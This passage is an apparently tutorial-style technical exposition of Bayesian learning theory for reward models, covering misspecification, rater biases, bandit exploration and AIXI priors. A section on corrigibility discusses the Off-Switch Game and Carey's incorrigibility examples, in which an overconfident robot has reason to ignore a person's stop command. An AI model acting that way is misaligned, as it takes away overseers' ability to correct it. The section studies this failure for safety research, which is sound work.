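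To see what sets the speed, suppose the reward depends only on how blunt an answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unknown is then a curve. Any reasonable curve is a sum of waves, in which the first few describe broad trends and the later ones describe fine detail. For example, if people like blunt answers except within a narrow range, the exception appears only in the later waves. In the model that Castillo works through, n observations measure the size of each wave with variance 1/n, and the prior for the size of wave k is normal, with mean zero and variance 1/k^(1+2α). A larger α means that the learner expects a smoother curve. The posterior mean is

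n/(n + k^(1+2α)) × measured size

so for wave k the prior counts for as much as k^(1+2α) observations.

| Wave (k) | Prior's worth in observations, α = 1 | Prior's worth in observations, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,187 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 22 billion |

The prior's pull on each wave eventually fades, as it did for the single weight on candour. But for any number of observations n, the prior still outweighs the data on some later waves. A learner with α = 3 would need 90 million observations to reduce the prior's share for the tenth wave to 10%.

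If β is the smoothness of the true curve, the error in the whole curve shrinks roughly as

n^(−min(α,β)/(2α+1))

With β = 1, a learner that assumes α = 1 needs eight times as much data to halve its error, and one that assumes α = 3 needs 128 times as much. A model with a fixed number of parameters needs only four times as much.

This prior is an example of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) gives the corresponding rate for the Matérn family, a popular choice whose smoothness the user sets. With d input features, 2α + 1 becomes 2α + d, and the rate is the best possible only if α = β. The number of features matters even more than a mismatch between α and β. For α = β = 2, halving the error takes about 5.7 times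 as much data with one feature and 128 times as much with ten. No other method has a better worst-case rate for functions of that smoothness, so faster learning requires the reward to have some simpler structure.

The squared exponential process, another standard prior, is more extreme because its random functions are infinitely smooth. Its support includes every continuous function, and it is consistent for all of them. But van der Vaart and van Zanten proved that when the true function has only finite smoothness, the error shrinks no faster than some power of 1/log n. If the error is proportional to 1/log n, going from a thousand observations to a million halves it, and halving it again takes a trillion. A bias towards smoothness therefore fades in principle, but still dominates at any sample size a developer could collect.

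With the same prior, the error shrinks very quickly when the true function is that smooth, at a rate close to 1/√n. A good fix is to put a prior on the scale over which the function varies, so that the data determine the scale. If that prior is suitable, the learner achieves the best rate for any β without knowing β in advance.

### Error bars that miss the truth

For a fixed list of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem also means that you can trust a learner's error bars, because the width of the posterior matches the random error in the estimate. Dennis Cox showed in 1993, and Freedman in 1999, that this can fail when the learner estimates a whole function.

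For the bluntness curve, with α = 3, the posterior's spread around its own estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−3/7), but if the true curve has β = 1, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/7). Ignoring constants, after ten million observations the learner would report an uncertainty of about 0.001 but could be wrong by about 0.1, which is 100 times as large. This ratio grows with more data. A 95% credible region, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, would then almost never contain the true curve.

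Error bars are more reliable for some broad summaries. Castillo's lectures include versions of the theorem for averages of the unknown function, and versions for the whole function that measure distance in a way that gives little weight to fine detail. A learner's error bars for how much people like bluntness on average might therefore be accurate, even though its error bars for a narrow exception are not.

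### Brittleness

In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) studied how much a conclusion can depend on unspecified details of the prior. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution of scores between 0 and 1, and states prior beliefs only about its first k moments (the averages of the score, its square, its cube and so on up to the kth power). Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs but differ in finer details. Owhadi and colleagues proved that, for any number of moments and any number of observed scores, if the scores are measured precisely enough, some of these priors give a posterior estimate as close to 0 as we like and others give one as close to 1 as we like.

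They illustrate one mechanism with a single score of 0.5. Model A has one parameter, θ, with a flat prior. Its score distribution leans towards 0 when θ is small and towards 1 when θ is large, and the estimated average after the score is one half. Model B is identical except in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where the density is divided by about a billion unless θ is at least 0.999. The narrower the gap, the closer the two models are in total variation. But in Model B a score of 0.5 is so improbable under lower values of θ that, after the score, the odds that θ is at least 0.999 are more than 1,000 to one, and the estimated average moves close to 1.

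One objection is that placing the gap requires already knowing the score. Owhadi and colleagues answer that in any analysis of sensitivity to the prior, the worst prior depends on the data. They add that excluding priors that depend on the data "too much" would be circular, because the degree of dependence determines the brittleness. They also argue that such priors are not isolated cases, since the number of directions in which the model is unstable grows with the number of observations.

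A better objection is that total variation is a poor measure of closeness here, because it compares the probabilities of events before the data arrive, while Bayes' rule uses the ratio of densities at the exact points observed. If we instead require two models' densities to differ by at most 1% everywhere, one score can change the odds between two values of θ by only about 2%. Even this stricter condition gives little protection with a large dataset, because a thousand differences of 1% can multiply to a factor of about 20,000.

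The theorem is consistent with Schwartz's because Schwartz fixes the prior and lets the data grow, whereas Owhadi and colleagues fix the data and search for the worst prior. In their example, if model B stays as it is, two more scores near the middle but outside the gap bring the estimate back to about one half. Their result is therefore a good reason to distrust a conclusion that depends on unexamined fine details of a prior, but it doesn't show that an ordinary bias in a fixed prior will persist.

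### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network has a finite number of weights, so the infinite-dimensional counterexamples do not strictly apply to it. The ordinary Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply either, because different weights can give exactly the same outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. Some continuous changes to the weights can also leave the outputs unchanged, which makes the Fisher information matrix singular. Statisticians call these models singular, and Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of Bayesian learning for them.

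The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and gives candour a reward of a × b. If raters are indifferent to candour, the correct reward is zero, and every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 produces it. If each weight has a flat prior between −1 and 1, the probability that the product is within 0.01 of zero is about 5.6%, compared with 1% for a single weight with the same prior. So a flat prior over the weights produces a prior over rewards that is concentrated near zero, which here means indifference to candour.

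Watanabe's theory measures this effect with a number λ, the learning coefficient. The prior probability of weights whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ describes the same quantity that Schwartz's theorem depends on. In a regular model with d parameters λ is d/2, but in a singular model it can be much smaller. In the example it is 1/2, although there are two weights. For large n,

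−log p(data) ≈ n × (lowest average loss) + λ log n

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood per observation. If the prior is positive at the best weights, its exact height there adds only a term that stops growing. The prior matters more if it is zero at some of those weights, because that can change λ itself.

The formula, applied to separate regions of weights, implies a preference for simple solutions that can last a long time. Suppose one region predicts each comparison worse by 0.001 on average, but its λ is lower by 10. The more accurate region overtakes it when 0.001 × n = 10 × log n, at about 117,000 comparisons. This preference comes from how many weights produce each reward, so no one had to write it into the prior.

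These theorems are about Bayesian learners, and Watanabe's formula also requires technical conditions on the model and the true distribution. Applying them to a reward model is an analogy, because developers train it by gradient descent from pretrained weights and never compute a posterior. One exact link is Radford Neal's result that a network with one hidden layer and suitably scaled random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. But pretrained weights are far from random, and nobody can determine an α or a λ for their bias towards one value.

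The analogy still helps in deciding what to measure. The earlier test with simulated raters, which is close to Diaconis and Freedman's advice to try out a prior on imaginary data, can also show how fast a bias fades. The developer gives the simulated raters a narrow exception to a general preference and trains the reward model on increasingly large samples. With eight times as much data, an error that shrinks as 1/n falls to an eighth of its original size, one that shrinks as n^(−1/3) falls to a half, and one that shrinks as n^(−1/7) falls only to about three-quarters. If the error on the exception falls that slowly, collecting comparisons about the exception itself will probably work better than enlarging the whole dataset.

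## Check whether the model of human feedback is wrong

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that one of the learner's hypotheses correctly describes how people produce feedback. It is safer to assume that none does, because raters get tired, skim long answers and copy each other, and no reward model accounts for all of that. If the model is wrong, a starting bias usually still fades, but the learner may converge on something other than what people value.

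### The hypothesis that predicts best

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes the set's members as the best approximations to the truth within the prior's support, measured by KL divergence.

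The reason is the same sum of log-likelihood ratios as in Savage's result. If P is the process that really generates the feedback, and A and B are two hypotheses, each observation changes the log odds of A against B by an average of

D(P‖B) − D(P‖A)

This is positive whenever A is nearer to P, even if A is wrong. For example, the true approval rate was 0.7 for the learner that allowed only 0.2 and 0.5. Its log odds in favor of 0.5 grew by about 0.5 per rating, so it would have converged on 0.5 after starting with any positive probability for that rate.

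The hypothesis closest to the truth by KL divergence may not be the one a developer would pick. Suppose raters approve of an answer 10% of the time and the learner allows only rates of 0.1% and 30%. The KL divergence is about 0.37 for 0.1% and 0.12 for 30%, so the learner settles on 30%, even though 0.1% is numerically closer to 10%. This happens because KL divergence is large when a hypothesis gives a fairly common event a probability near zero.

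Kleijn and van der Vaart extended Berk's result to infinite-dimensional models and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Their conditions for a given rate resemble those for a correct model, with the hypothesis nearest the truth in place of the truth itself. If every mixture of two hypotheses is also in the model, there is at most one nearest distribution. Lian reached similar rates with a martingale argument in *On rates of convergence for posterior distributions under misspecification*.

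Some wrong assumptions are harmless. Suppose a learner estimates how raters' average score depends on an answer's features, and wrongly assumes that the errors around that average are normally distributed. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that it can still find the right averages.

If the learner's model of human feedback is wrong, its error bars can be unreliable. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that the posterior still approaches a narrowing normal distribution that does not depend on the prior, but the width can be wrong. If the learner assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 3, its 95% interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time, however many scores it sees. The figure is also about 49% if the assumed standard deviation is right but each rater submits the same score nine times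 and the learner treats the copies as independent.

### A learner that keeps changing its mind

*Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even though the model is wrong. Without such conditions, the posterior may never converge. Berk's earlier paper gives an example of this, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a simple one with a fair coin.

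Suppose raters approve of flattering answers exactly half the time, but the learner allows only approval rates of 0.25 and 0.75. An approval is three times as probable under 0.75, and a disapproval is three times as probable under 0.25. Starting from even odds,

log odds of 0.75 against 0.25 = (approvals − disapprovals) × log 3

The two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the log odds move randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall. Their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of ratings.

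| Ratings | Typical lead of one verdict | Odds at that lead | Chance that the learner is at least 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁷ to 1 | 99.6% |

A walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. The learner therefore becomes almost certain of one wrong rate, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. The switches are irregular, with very long gaps between them. In about 41% of long runs, one of the two rates is ahead for more than 90% of the time, so a developer watching a single run could easily think the learner had settled on an answer.

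Two ratings are enough to offset prior odds of nine to one, so the prior has almost no effect here. Two learners with different priors and the same ratings would agree nearly all the time, and the earlier test of training from two starting points would miss the problem. Training on two separate samples of ratings is a better test, because the learners would favour opposite rates in about half of all trials.

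An exact tie is unusual. If raters approve 51% of the time, 0.75 is slightly closer to the truth, and the log odds drift towards it by about 0.022 per rating. The learner eventually settles on 0.75, which is 0.24 too high, and stays there.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, found that a more cautious way of updating can do better than Bayes' rule:

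new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

Here γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n, so the learner becomes more cautious, which offsets the growing confidence of an ordinary Bayesian. They proved that, for a finite list of hypotheses and a finite set of outcomes, the learner's forecasts converge to the best forecast that any mixture of the hypotheses could make. In the flattery example, the best mixture weights 0.25 and 0.75 equally and correctly forecasts 50%.

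Raising every likelihood to a fixed power below 1 is another kind of caution, but it doesn't help. It has the same limit as Bayes' rule, and in this example it only makes the swings smaller. Even the rule that works improves the learner's forecast more than its understanding, because the learner is still divided between "most people like flattery" and "most people dislike it" and has no hypothesis that people are evenly split.

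### Bad curves that add up to a good forecast

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that when a model is wrong, Bayes' rule can fail to find the best hypothesis in it at realistic sample sizes, even in ordinary regression. Many statisticians expect Bayes' rule to find that hypothesis, using Berk's theorem as a rule of thumb.

In their main experiments, an outcome depends on four features:

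outcome = 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

The learner has up to 50 features to choose from, or 100 in a second version, and doesn't know how many matter. It assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. This is true in the correct-model experiments, where the variance is 1/40. In the others, half of the observations are "easy", with every feature and the outcome exactly zero, and the other half have a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance is unchanged. The model still contains a hypothesis with the right four coefficients, and that hypothesis is the nearest to the truth in KL divergence.

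With the correct model, Bayesian inference did very well, and adding 50 more irrelevant features made no difference. With the wrong model, it used too many features, predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered with enough data, but needed more data with 100 features than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited features it might never recover, though their evidence is from simulations, not a proof.

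The easy observations cause the problem. A Bayesian forecast averages over many hypotheses, and the complicated ones all agree at zero but differ elsewhere. Their average therefore has low uncertainty at zero and high uncertainty elsewhere. This matches the real pattern of the noise, which no single hypothesis in the model can do. As a result, the mixture gets a high likelihood even though it predicts the outcome poorly.

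Their repair, called SafeBayes, gives the data less weight:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Ordinary Bayes uses η = 1, and with η = 0 nothing is learned. To choose η, SafeBayes tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and checks how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior predicts the next observation. It keeps the value that gives the best predictions. This test exposes the problem because a curve drawn at random from a set of bad curves will predict badly, even if their average predicts well. SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was right and far better when the model was wrong.

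Grünwald and van Ommen call their own set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) reanalyses their example and traces part of the difficulty to the prior, which ties the uncertainty about the coefficients to the noise variance. With that prior, the posterior ends up near the best parameters only if the number of features is small relative to the number of observations. A prior that sets the coefficient uncertainty and the noise variance separately removes this condition.

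Preference data may well have the same mixture of trivial and difficult cases, so it is worth testing for this failure in a reward model that averages over many hypotheses. Down-weighting the data protects against this failure but makes the starting bias fade more slowly. The prior on the weight for candour was equivalent to 16 comparisons. If η is 0.4, each comparison counts for only 0.4 of its usual information, so the same prior is equivalent to 40 comparisons.

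### Rater error learned as a value

Down-weighting doesn't help if the nearest hypothesis is the problem. Suppose people, on reflection, don't care how long an answer is, but hurried raters take length as a sign of effort and in effect add 0.5 to the longer answer's reward. When two answers are equally good, these raters pick the longer one with probability σ(0.5), or about 62% of the time.

A Bradley–Terry model with a weight for length but no term for rater error fits these choices best when that weight is 0.5. The table follows three learners, each with a normal prior worth about 16 comparisons.

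| Comparisons | Start at −0.5 | Start at 0 | Start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 144 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1,584 | 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

All three learners' estimates converge to 0.5, whatever their prior. The learner that started at the correct value, zero, moves steadily away from it. After 1,584 comparisons, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, so each learner assigns almost all its probability to the false conclusion that people value length for its own sake. A developer would correctly find that the initial bias had faded, even though all three estimates are wrong.

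Adding a term for rater error makes the model correct, but the comparisons then determine only the sum of the real value and the error, as they did with honesty and pleasantness. A learner that starts with both centred on zero, and with equal uncertainty about each, ends up with 0.25 for each, however many comparisons of the same kind it receives. This removes the permanent error but makes the result depend permanently on the starting assumptions, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Adding the term is still preferable, because the learner's estimates now show the remaining uncertainty.

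Evidence from a different source can resolve this. If people with plenty of time to read pick the longer of two equally good answers only half the time, the value of length is close to zero and the 0.5 comes from rater error.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such biases in four reward models and three commercial language models used as judges. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, producing a pair that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

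The models preferred the answer with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

The four reward models' training data give some idea of the causes. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. People also liked list formatting in the controlled pairs, where the reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time. For list formatting, the models had mostly learned what raters chose.

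People were, however, less favourable to jargon in the controlled pairs than in the training data, so in the training data it probably accompanied something else that they liked. If people choose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, a model with a weight for jargon and nothing else would give it a bonus of about 0.18. Even that small bonus would make a reward model rank the answer with more jargon first in every pair that was otherwise equal.

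To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on extra comparisons in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated version of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change on a general benchmark for reward models. Vagueness and jargon improved most. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had not overvalued those features and the training overcorrected. No rater had compared the new answers. The researchers decided which features were undesirable and built that decision into the data, so the method depends on their being right.

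### Raters who differ for reasons the model cannot see

The model of human feedback can be wrong even when raters make no mistakes, because they may want different things. A reward model usually gives each answer one score, with no information about who is judging or what they need the answer for. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It proves that, when every pair of answers is equally common in the data, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it would beat an option chosen at random.

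Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With unlimited comparisons of all three pairs and A's score set to zero, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are as follows.

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 20% | −1.24 |

The model ranks B first and predicts that raters will choose A over B 42% of the time, but they actually do so 60% of the time. B scores well because everybody prefers it to C. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, the model ranks A first, though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

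B might be the better choice, since it is nobody's last choice. But the developer never chose this voting rule, and the outcome depends on which other answers happened to be in the dataset. Neither the prior nor the number of comparisons affects this. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread shows that something is missing from the model. In their experiments, this method detected hidden context and made chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to get round their safety training.

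### How large an error can a small mistake cause?

Learning from behaviour requires a model of how people pursue their goals, and that model can be wrong in more ways than a model of choices between two answers. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) discusses people with long-term plans. A student may revise for an exam every evening. A system that watches for a few weeks and underestimates how far ahead the student plans may conclude that the student enjoys revising. More evenings of revision would only strengthen that conclusion.

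*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses mathematically how far a person's behaviour can differ from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Skalse and Abate later concluded, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

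Assuming the wrong discount factor can distort the values a learner infers. Suppose someone is just barely willing to give up 1 unit of value today for a benefit that arrives 50 steps later. If their discount factor is 0.95, the benefit is worth 13 to them when it arrives, but a learner that assumes 0.90 will infer 194. With a delay of 20 steps, the error is much smaller, because the true value is 2.8 and the learner infers 8.2.

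Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identified assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model reliably helps.

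These results are compatible, because an error in the learned weights can be proportional to the modelling error and still be much larger. Suppose one type of comparison reveals w₁ + w₂, the sum of the weights on honesty and pleasantness, and another reveals w₁ + 0.9w₂. The learner finds w₂ by subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by ten. If a slight rater bias shifts one result by 0.05, which changes the raters' choices by about one percentage point, the estimate of w₂ is wrong by 0.5. Comparisons in which the features vary separately therefore also prevent small modelling errors from causing large errors in the weights.

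### Uncertainty about what the feedback means

Letting the learner doubt its own model a little is a natural precaution, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a tiny amount of doubt can make differences between priors permanent.

Suppose two learners use how often users approve of candid answers to judge whether those answers help them. Both learners think approvals are informative. The first expects an approval rate within 0.005 of 0.70 if candour helps and within 0.005 of 0.30 if it doesn't. The second expects 0.72 and 0.28 respectively, with the same margin. Each also assigns a 1% probability to approvals being unrelated to whether candour helps, in which case any rate is equally likely. The first starts with a probability of one third that candour helps, and the second with two thirds.

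If the long-run rate is 0.70, the first learner becomes 99.98% sure that candour helps. Neither of the second learner's main hypotheses predicted that rate, so it treats approvals as uninformative and returns to its starting probability of two thirds. Their probabilities will stay a third apart permanently. If the rate is 0.72, the second learner becomes almost certain that candour helps, and the first returns to its starting probability of one third.

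Both learners have seen the same approvals and make the same predictions about future ones. They disagree only about what the approvals mean. At the start, each was about 99% sure it would learn the truth and nearly as sure the other would not.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every model in which learners are certain what the signals mean, some arbitrarily small doubt produces lasting disagreement of this kind, though not every small doubt does. Within a broad class of cases, whether it does depends on how quickly the learner's probabilities fall for rates further from the one it expects. The disagreement vanishes as the doubt does if the probabilities fall exponentially, as in a normal distribution, but may not if they fall more slowly, such as by an inverse power of the distance.

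The learners can also nearly agree for a long time before they diverge. Early on, the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.70 from 0.72, so both learners take it as a sign that candour helps. They diverge only once the estimate is precise enough to tell these rates apart. A developer who compares two models at one dataset size could miss this, and should check whether the difference between them keeps shrinking with more data.

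If a learner is certain of a wrong model of human feedback, more data removes its starting bias but not the error the model causes. A learner that is uncertain about its model may avoid that error but keep some of its starting bias. Which is worse depends on how good the starting beliefs were, and the developer can't learn that from more feedback of the same kind.

### Will a mistaken learner still accept correction?

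Some researchers hope that a system uncertain about human values would let people correct it, which would make its other errors less dangerous. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell gave a simple version of the argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person knows what they want and chooses well, waiting is at least as good as either alternative.

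Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth 1 and 0.4 to it being worth −2, and the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. Acting at once is worth −0.2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.53, so the robot waits.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) objected that the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command depends on its model being right. Carey constructed examples in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes this incentive.

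In the example above, suppose a wrong model has made the robot 99.9% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 0.997 and waiting only 0.949, because the person might stop it by mistake. If the person does tell it to stop, the robot still values the action at 0.94 and has a reason to ignore them. Three independent commands would be enough to make it stop, but no number would be enough if the model gave the harmful possibility a probability of zero.

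More feedback can make a learner more confident in a wrong estimate. After 1,584 comparisons, the estimate from the learner that treated rater error as a preference for long answers was ten standard errors from the true value. That learner would classify a user's decision to cut a long answer short as a mistake.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) shows that when people are imperfect, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. It also examines what happens when the robot has the wrong features or misjudges how rational people are, and proposes that the robot try to detect such errors and lean toward obedience. Carey wanted a guarantee with weaker requirements, under which a robot follows shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part of it works, even if its prior and reward function are wrong.

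Carey's position seems stronger, because a robot can detect only some of the errors in its model. The learner that allowed only approval rates of 0.25 and 0.75 could easily detect its error after 100 ratings, because it would have seen about 50 approvals, nearly six standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts. But the learner with the length bonus correctly predicts that raters will choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, so comparing its predictions with more ratings would never reveal that the bonus is a mistake.

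## Check whether the learner's own behaviour decides what it learns from

In the cases so far, the feedback mostly didn't depend on what the learner did. But an assistant that learns while people use it gets ratings only for the answers it gives. If a starting bias stops it from giving a certain kind of answer, it may never get the ratings that would correct the bias.

Part of Doob's argument still holds. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, point out that a Bayesian's probabilities remain a martingale whatever actions the learner takes, so they still settle. The next step, that an infinite series of observations reveals the true hypothesis, fails. The observations now reveal only what happens after the actions the learner keeps taking, so its beliefs can settle at a point where its preferred action gives it no new information.

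### An option the learner stops trying

Statisticians call a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs a multi-armed bandit. Suppose an assistant can give each user either a cautious answer or a candid one. Users approve of 50% of cautious answers and 70% of candid ones, but the assistant has only the first figure. It gives whichever answer has the higher estimated approval rate, and picks the candid one if they tie.

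With the Beta(2,8) prior, the learner estimates a 20% approval rate for candour and never tries it, so its estimate is still 20% after a million users. In the first example, the same learner's estimate reached 69.5% after a thousand ratings of candid answers.

A favourable prior helps, but a learner may still stop trying candour after an unlucky start. With a Beta(3,2) prior, it stops giving candid answers once disapprovals outnumber approvals by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.3/0.7)², or about 18%. The decision is permanent because the learner learns nothing about candid answers from giving cautious ones.

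| Prior for candour | Starting estimate | Lead of disapprovals that ends the trials | Chance of giving up candour for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,8) | 0.2 | None needed | 100% |
| Beta(3,2) | 0.6 | 2 | 18% |
| Beta(8,2) | 0.8 | 7 | 0.3% |

Pessimism about an option therefore tends to last longer than optimism, because an optimistic learner tries the option and finds out whether it was right. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes how a shared optimistic prior makes a learner of this kind rotate through untried options.

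This problem can occur even when the priors are correct. Suppose the learner is unsure about both options, its priors are independent, and the true approval rates are drawn from those priors. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that the chance of never trying the second option is at least the gap between the two prior means. If the means are 0.6 and 0.4, that is at least 20%. In this example, the proof tracks the learner's current estimate for the first option minus 0.4. This difference starts at 0.2 and is a martingale, so its average stays at 0.2. It is zero or less when the learner first switches and can never exceed 1, so the learner must fail to switch at least 20% of the time. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) adds that if both priors have positive density everywhere, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Even after trying each option a few times, a learner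 that has no prior and follows the observed averages can abandon the better option for good; proving this is an exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019).

### Patience does not guarantee learning

A learner that cares about future users has a reason to experiment, but the experiment may not be worth its cost. Suppose the assistant gives probability p to candid answers having a 70% approval rate and otherwise expects 20%. Suppose also, generously, that a single trial would reveal which is true. The trial costs 0.3 − 0.5p in expected approval. If candour turns out to be better, the assistant gains 0.2 on every later answer, which is worth 1.8 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. The trial is worthwhile only if

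1.8p > 0.3 − 0.5p

which means that p must be above about 13%. With a discount factor of 0.99 the threshold drops to about 1.5%. Real trials reveal less, so the true thresholds are higher. Below them, an ideally rational assistant never tries candour, even though it gives the truth a positive probability.

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) introduced this problem to economics with a shop that learns about demand from the prices it sets. Even a shop that experiments optimally may never find out which price is best. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) showed that, for more general choices, complete learning is optimal in some cases and incomplete learning in others.

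The learner can also get stuck gradually. Let x be how candid an answer is, from 0 to 1. Under one hypothesis the approval rate is 0.7 − (x − 0.8)², and under the other it is 0.7 − (x − 0.2)². An assistant that finds them equally likely chooses x = 0.5, where both predict 61% approval. The results can't show it which hypothesis is right, so it keeps choosing 0.5, though it could be getting 70% approval.

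If the learner starts slightly away from even odds, it chooses an x close to 0.5 and learns a little. An approval then moves its belief about 30% further from even odds, and a disapproval moves it about 46% closer. The average distance doesn't change, but the typical distance shrinks by about 8% per rating, so the belief has a good chance of drifting to even odds and staying there. Loertscher and McLennan proved that this can happen for any number of hypotheses, and that such behaviour can be optimal for a learner that puts some value on the future.

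If a learner's model of feedback is wrong, the nearest hypothesis in Berk's sense can depend on what the learner does. The raters described earlier approved of candour about facts more often than candour about their own work. A learner that assumes a single approval rate will settle near 0.9 if it mostly offers candour about facts, and near 0.5 if it mostly offers candour about people's work. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined a resting point for such learners, the Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the learner's behaviour is the best given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit to the data that behaviour produces. There can be several such equilibria, and the starting bias can determine which one the learner reaches.

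### The dogmatic prior

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's prediction method to action. It gives every computable environment some prior probability and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Changing the programming language adds only a bounded amount of error to a Solomonoff learner's predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar bound holds for AIXI.

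Take any computable policy π, such as flattering every user. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary prior expectation while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then define

new prior = ½ × punishing environment + (ε/2) × ordinary prior

With ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to one in favour of the punishing environment. Seven bits of evidence would offset them, but the agent gets none while it follows π, because the two parts then predict the same observations. AIXI values departing from π at no more than ε/(1+ε), just under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore keeps flattering people as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if candour would earn 0.9.

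This prior passes the earlier check on support, since every computable environment has positive probability. Leike and Hutter designed it to cause trouble, but the assistant with the Beta(2,8) prior fails in the same way with an ordinary pessimistic belief. The fear may also be justified, because some mistakes are irreversible and an agent cannot safely test which ones.

### Methods that keep exploring

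Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration or optimism to the agent. Thompson sampling (1933) adds exploration by drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. In the bandit example, the assistant draws an approval rate for candour and gives a candid answer if the draw is above 0.5. The Beta(2,8) prior produces such a draw about 2% of the time, which is often enough for the assistant to start gathering data on candour.

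| Candid answers given | Approvals | Chance that the next answer is candid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 7 | 32% |
| 20 | 14 | 64% |
| 100 | 70 | Over 99.9% |

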